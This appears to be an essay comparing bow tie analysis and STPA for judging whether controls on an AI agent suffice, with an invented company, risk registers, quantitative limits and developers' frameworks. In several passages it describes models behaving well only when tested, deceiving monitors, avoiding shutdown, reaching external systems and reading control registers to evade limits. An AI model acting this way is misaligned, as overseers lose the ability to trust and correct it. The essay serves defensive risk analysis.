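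In the example system, revoking the credentials that the agent shares with the backup program leads to an accidental loss only if a disk later fails. An outsider who knew about the shared credentials could deliberately cause a false alarm, wait until the last backup was weeks old, and then attack the live database. The bow tie shows the revocation only as a protection, so it doesn't show that someone could use it as part of an attack.

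A bow tie can include an attacker as a threat, as the example does with hidden instructions. But attackers look for the line with the fewest barriers, whereas the layout suggests that they will stay on one line and meet its barriers in order. If the company improves its filter, some of them will stop sending messages and try to steal a credential instead, so the number of attempts on one line depends on the barriers on another. The team would have to redraw its threats after each major improvement.

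STPA does not remove the need for imagination either, as the attacks that the defenders missed in the Carnegie Mellon exercise with drones show.

An AI model that works against its overseers is a harder case for both techniques. A chemical reactor can mislead its operators, but such a model can also choose what its overseers see. Koessler and Schuett expect STPA to be more useful for keeping a model within limits (control) than for giving it the right goals (alignment). In one of their scenarios, a researcher talks to a model so often that they secretly come to believe it is conscious and connect it to the internet to "liberate" it. In STPA terms, the controlled process has changed the controller's beliefs.

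This undermines the usual remedy for a false belief, which is more feedback. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The test results are accurate and arrive on time, but they give the overseers a false picture of what the model does at other times. More tests of the same kind would only make the overseers more confident in that picture. The analyst therefore has to ask whether the model could influence each signal in the control structure. For instance, a log that the database writes is safer than the agent's own report, provided the agent cannot edit the log.

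Bow ties have a similar problem. A team can enter "the model hides a harmful change from the reviewer" as a threat, but most of the barriers against it will be monitors or reviewers that the model may also be able to deceive, so they could all fail for the same reason. A barrier that doesn't depend on detecting deception, such as a limit on what the model can access, would probably help more than another monitor.

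### A trial that nobody has run

No one appears to have tested bow tie analysis and STPA head to head on an AI system. Researchers could plant about 20 flaws in a copy of a system like the invented company's, then apply both techniques to it. This would avoid the main problem of the fertiliser study, where one technique had already missed the flaw that mattered.

The flaws would have to be of several kinds, such as a weak barrier, a credential that two programs share, an alert that reaches nobody, and two controls that work against each other. A set made up mostly of missing feedback would unfairly favor STPA, while one made up mostly of weak barriers would unfairly favor bow tie analysis.

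Several teams should use each technique, so that one gifted analyst cannot decide the result. All teams would need the same documents, training and hours. Some teams should use both techniques. Others should just list whatever worries them, because a structured technique is worth learning only if it beats such a list. The bow tie teams need a list of hazards before they can start. The researchers could give every team the same list, or let each team write its own and count the time that takes.

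The trial could measure the following:

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Flaws found | Count the planted flaws on each team's list, plus any others that tests confirm |
| False alarms | Count the reported problems that tests show to be harmless or impossible |
| Overlap | Compare the lists of teams with the same technique, then of teams with different ones |
| Cost | Add up the hours that everyone spent, including training |
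| Clarity | Show the results to managers and ask which control to repair first and who is responsible for it |

The last measure is there because defenders of the bow tie value it mainly for communication, and a count of flaws would ignore that.

A team can also find many flaws without making the system much safer, if the flaws are minor or its recommendations don't work. So the researchers should have engineers repair one copy of the system for each team, following that team's recommendations and with the same budget for each copy. They could then run the agent on every copy for the same number of tasks, have skilled people attack each one, and count the records each copy permanently loses.

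## How could a developer use both to decide whether its controls suffice?

A developer about to release a model cannot wait for such a trial. Koessler and Schuett advise starting with a bow tie and then using STPA for the complex issues. That order makes sense, but a bow tie does not find hazards, so the company should first write down the losses it wants to prevent and the events that could cause them. This is the first step of STPA and takes little time.

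### The order of work

For the invented company, the whole procedure might look like this:

1. List the losses and the serious events that could lead to them, such as a destructive command from the agent or a silent stop of the hourly backups.
2. Draw a bow tie for each event and take out every entry that isn't a barrier.
3. Apply STPA wherever controls affect one another or a person and software share a decision.
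4. Put the results back into the bow ties. Some loss scenarios become degradation factors, and others need a bow tie of their own.
5. State how well each barrier has to work, test it, and enter the result in a register.
6. Compare the results with a limit on risk and decide whether the agent may keep its write access.

The engineer's approval needs STPA because it is on every threat line and the engineer relies on the agent's own summary. Revoking credentials also needs it, because that can stop the backups. The company can analyze the filter later, since planted messages can show most of what it needs to know.

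Some risks, such as the gradual weakening of controls described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, have no clear top event. A developer should skip the bow tie for these risks and use STPA.

### When to do it, and with whom

Koessler and Schuett want companies to assess risks at regular intervals and before each important decision. They cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deploying a model and 94% agreed that they should do so before training one.

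| Occasion | Main question |
|---|---|
| Before training | If the model turns out more capable than expected, can staff contain it or stop the run? |
| Before deployment | Does every barrier have recent evidence that it works well enough? |
| After a change of model | Which test results came from the old model? |
| After an incident | Was this path on a bow tie? If not, why did nobody think of it? |

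STPA is the better technique before training, when nobody can measure the model's failure rate yet. In Koessler and Schuett's example, the loss is that the model escapes human control, and the hazards include the model avoiding shutdown or gaining internet access. Tests during training provide the feedback, so an analyst can ask who would read the results and how fast that person could stop the run.

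The invented company does not train models, but it should check its controls at similar points. It should do the analysis before it first gives the agent write access and repeat the tests when its supplier replaces the model behind the agent.

After an incident, a developer should review its other controls as well as the one that failed. In August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal test, OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

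Koessler and Schuett recommend workshops led by someone who knows the technique, with people from different parts of the company. They warn that unskilled use can create a false sense of security. At the invented company, the workshop needs the engineer, the database administrator, someone from the security team and someone good at breaking into systems. It also needs the manager who sets the engineer's deadlines, because only the manager can reduce the workload. Since analysts often disagree, two people should draw the control structure separately and compare their versions.

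A frontier developer's workshop should include whoever has the authority to pause a model. If nobody knows who that is, the developer has found a gap in its controls.

### The control register

The main product is a register with one entry per control. These are two entries for the example system, with invented figures:

| | Engineer's approval | Restoring a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of engineering | The database administrator |
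| Required performance | Stops at least nine in ten of the dangerous commands that get past the filter; covers every route to the live database | Recovers lost records in at least 19 of 20 cases; staff notice a loss within 30 days |
| Evidence | The engineer approved 4 of 50 planted commands | All 12 drills succeeded; nobody has tested whether staff would notice a loss |
| Test interval | Monthly, and during every data migration | Monthly |
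| Review at once if | The agent gets a new model, tool or credential; requests exceed 40 a day | An hourly copy fails; the storage or the 30-day limit changes; a real loss occurs |

A control's owner should be able to fix it, not just take the blame when it fails. The head of engineering therefore owns the approval step, since the engineer can't redesign the screen or turn away work.

Neither control has yet shown the required performance, though both look fine. The engineer approved four of the 50 commands, a failure rate of 8%, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as about 17%. A test with 200 commands would be enough if the engineer approved no more than 12. The twelve successful drills are weaker evidence still, since by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) the restoration could fail up to 25% of the time. The company would need about 60 successes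 in a row. Software could reach that number in two months by restoring a sample of records every night, though this would not test whether staff notice a loss.

An entry also has to state where the control must operate. Anthropic has filters meant to keep its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Their failure rate in those chats was therefore 100%, however well they performed in tests. Planting a test request each month in every place where people use the model would probably have revealed the gap within weeks.

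For controls against attackers, the evidence may come from comparing search methods. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for ways around its biological weapons filters, then compared the system's findings with those of outsiders who had searched in return for rewards between April and September 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the system met the company's goal of matching or exceeding the outsiders' combined findings. This is good evidence about the search, which the company can repeat after every update, but it doesn't show how many ways around the filters remain.

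### Where the limit comes from

Neither technique includes a limit on acceptable risk, so regulators, customers or the company's own managers have to set one. In aviation, the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of flying by one aircraft. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use this example to argue that AI needs limits on risk, not only on what a model can do.

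A method published in December 2025 estimates the harm from a scenario by multiplying how often people attempt it, how likely they are to get through every step, and how much damage a successful attempt does. Experts estimate these numbers first for attackers without AI, then for attackers who have a model that can solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. A simulation combines the experts' ranges into a result such as the probability that a year's damage will exceed a given sum.

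Murray and colleagues list four steps for comparing such a scenario with a general limit. Suppose the invented company will accept one permanent loss of customer records every ten years, or 0.1 a year:

1. **Work out how much of the total risk the scenario represents.** The managers guess that hidden instructions account for half.
2. **Convert the general limit into one for the scenario.** Half of 0.1 is 0.05 losses a year.
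3. **Find out how good the controls must be.** With 100 dangerous commands a year and a restoration that fails one time in twenty, the filter and the engineer may both miss at most one command in 100 (100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05).
4. **Measure the controls and compare.** In a joint test with 1,000 planted cases, both miss 35. This corresponds to 0.175 losses a year, three and a half times the limit.

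The controls do not suffice. The company can remove the shared cause that makes the filter and the engineer fail together, or improve the restoration until it fails only one time in 70. If it removes the shared cause, it would have to see no more than four joint failures in a new test of 1,000 cases to be reasonably sure of meeting the limit.

The guess in the first step is also too generous. Ambiguous instructions lead to another 0.05 losses a year (10 × 0.1 × 0.05), which uses up the other half of the limit and leaves nothing for a broken disk. The shares of all scenarios must add up to no more than the limit, and the company should keep part of the limit in reserve for scenarios nobody has thought of.

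The invented company can get most of these numbers by counting, but for a biological attack or a loss of control, Murray and colleagues have to rely mainly on expert judgement. As a test, they sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he is only one expert, and his field has plenty of past attacks to learn from. They also concede that their scenarios lean towards what has happened before and that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme harm. An estimate for such a risk can help show which assumption matters most, but it would be a weak reason to release a model.

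Some requirements don't need a failure rate. Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the rest. STPA and bow tie analysis can supply both. Many STPA requirements are firm, meaning they are either met or not, such as the requirement that the backup program has its own credentials. The barriers on a bow tie have failure rates. The company could therefore insist that every firm requirement is met and that expected losses stay within the limit. It can give firm guarantees only about the software around the agent, because nobody can yet prove how the model will behave.

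### Safety cases and decisions

A safety case divides the main claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. It should also list defeaters, the conditions under which a claim would be false.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The company will permanently lose records at most once in ten years | The four claims below |
| It has identified the serious events | The list of losses and the STPA |
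| Each barrier works as well as required | The tests in the register |
| The barriers rarely fail together | The joint tests and the loss scenarios |
| Staff will notice if any of this changes | The review conditions and their owners |

Leveson objects that people who write safety cases look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook other evidence. She wants them to try to show that it is unsafe. Touzet and colleagues share part of this concern and want risk models to inform safety cases, not be replaced by them. STPA helps here because its loss scenarios already describe defeaters, which are reasons a claim in the safety case could be false. For example, the claim about the engineer's approval is false if the screen does not name the database. The people writing the safety case then have to show that the company has fixed the screen.

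Koessler and Schuett point out that using a technique may be easier and cheaper than acting on its results. A company should therefore decide in advance what happens when a control falls short. At the invented company, a failed or overdue test could automatically reduce the agent to read-only access. A named manager could restore its previous access for a few weeks by accepting the shortfall in writing. That manager's bonus should not depend on how much work the agent finishes.

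### What the large developers do

At the end of 2025, Murray and colleagues described frontier developers' safety frameworks as systems of capability thresholds. A company tests what its model can do and adds safeguards when the model passes a threshold. Testing capabilities is different from measuring the risk that remains after the safeguards are added.

Anthropic has since moved closer to such a measurement. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must discuss how effective the safeguards are and how much risk remains. It must also mention noteworthy changes in the safeguards since the previous report. The policy's four main sections don't mention bow ties or STPA.

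Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is arranged like a safety case. Its part on misaligned models has eight numbered claims, separate assessments for specific pathways to harm, and a list of limitations. It distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, much as a bow tie separates reactive from preventive barriers. However, it describes risk in words that can't be compared with a numerical limit. The claims use phrases such as "likely to be mitigated", and the overall rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low".

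An older plan comes even closer to a bow tie. In October 2024, as Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates, the company planned four layers against misuse, each meant to catch what got past the one before:

- access controls;
- filters that work in real time;
- slower monitoring of the model's answers;
- a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks.

A bow tie would add which of these layers act before a user has the dangerous answer, and what could disable several at once.

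OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers how the company will confirm that its safeguards are sufficient. Reports on the safeguards' effectiveness inform the decision to deploy a model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework. Google DeepMind's framework, according to Touzet and colleagues, proposes using safety cases to help determine how robust its safeguards need to be.

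A company can also change a limit it sets for itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't provide them. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with plans it expects to achieve whatever its competitors do, and with recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. That may be true, but a limit that depends on what competitors do is of little use for deciding whether a set of controls suffices.

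Companies can still pause model releases without having set a numerical limit. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and how it uses outsiders to assess whether the safeguards work. The law lets the developer choose the method and the acceptable level of risk.

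The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about analysis. Signatories have to model how serious harm could come about, a requirement Touzet and colleagues welcome. Signatories also have to write their own criteria for acceptable risk, with a margin for uncertainty about their safeguards, and use these criteria to decide whether to go ahead.

A bow tie or an STPA could supply much of the analysis for either set of rules. Developers tend to address their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May that relates its practices to both sets of rules, and Anthropic addresses SB 53 outside its main policy.

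### Figures that show whether controls still work

A published framework describes controls at one moment. Carlucci and colleagues want developers to report operational figures regularly as well, which current rules do not generally require:

| Figure | What a worsening trend would suggest |
|---|---|
| Share of the agent's activity that the monitoring covers | The agent has moved into places where nobody is watching |
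| Time from an alert to an intervention | Staff will stop the agent too late |
| Amount of agent-written code compared with reviewers' capacity, plus the quality of a sample of reviews | Reviewers approve code without reading it properly |
| Number and age of exceptions to permissions or isolation | Temporary exceptions have become permanent |

These figures are most useful as review conditions in the register. Suppose the invented company's engineer can judge 40 requests a day carefully. If requests rise from 30 to 60 a day, the load goes from 75% to 150% of capacity, and the company can tell without waiting for the next test that the failure rate from the last one no longer applies.

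The sample of reviews matters because a reviewer can easily improve a single figure, such as the size of the backlog, by approving everything.

Some of these figures would help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues propose two tiers of disclosure. The public would get totals or redacted figures, while an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, would get the full data in confidence. The auditor needs the full data because summaries can hide the cases that matter. For example, if staff answer 99 alerts in ten minutes each and leave one for five days, the median is still ten minutes.

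Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees, are one candidate for the second tier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has begun working with them. He wants legislation to include them, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing. An evaluator inside the company could check whether the reviewers are keeping up, which is hard to do from a report.

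### Attackers and paperwork

A good bow tie shows which path has the fewest barriers, and a loss scenario is close to a plan of attack, so both could help an attacker. The company can publish its top events and whether each control passed its latest test, but share the exact thresholds and unfixed weaknesses only with a small group. At the invented company, the limit of 100 changed records a minute should stay confidential.

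If the register is in a shared folder that the agent can search, a misled or misaligned agent could also read it and learn how to stay below the limit. The agent should not be able to read or edit the register.

However, people cannot repair weaknesses they aren't allowed to know about, and a control that works only while nobody understands it is weak anyway. Each control's owner needs to see at least the full entry for that control and for the controls that depend on it.

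The other danger is that staff treat the analysis as paperwork. They may copy last year's diagram, change the date and call the controls adequate. Outside checks do not necessarily prevent this. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to review roughly once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were good. The policy separately provides for outside experts to judge the reasoning in some risk reports, which is the more valuable check.

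A register in which every control always passes is a warning sign, because controls sometimes fail real tests. The company could reward testers for getting past a control and record what changed in the system after each analysis. If several analyses in a row have changed nothing, the company should make the tests harder or spend the time on something else.
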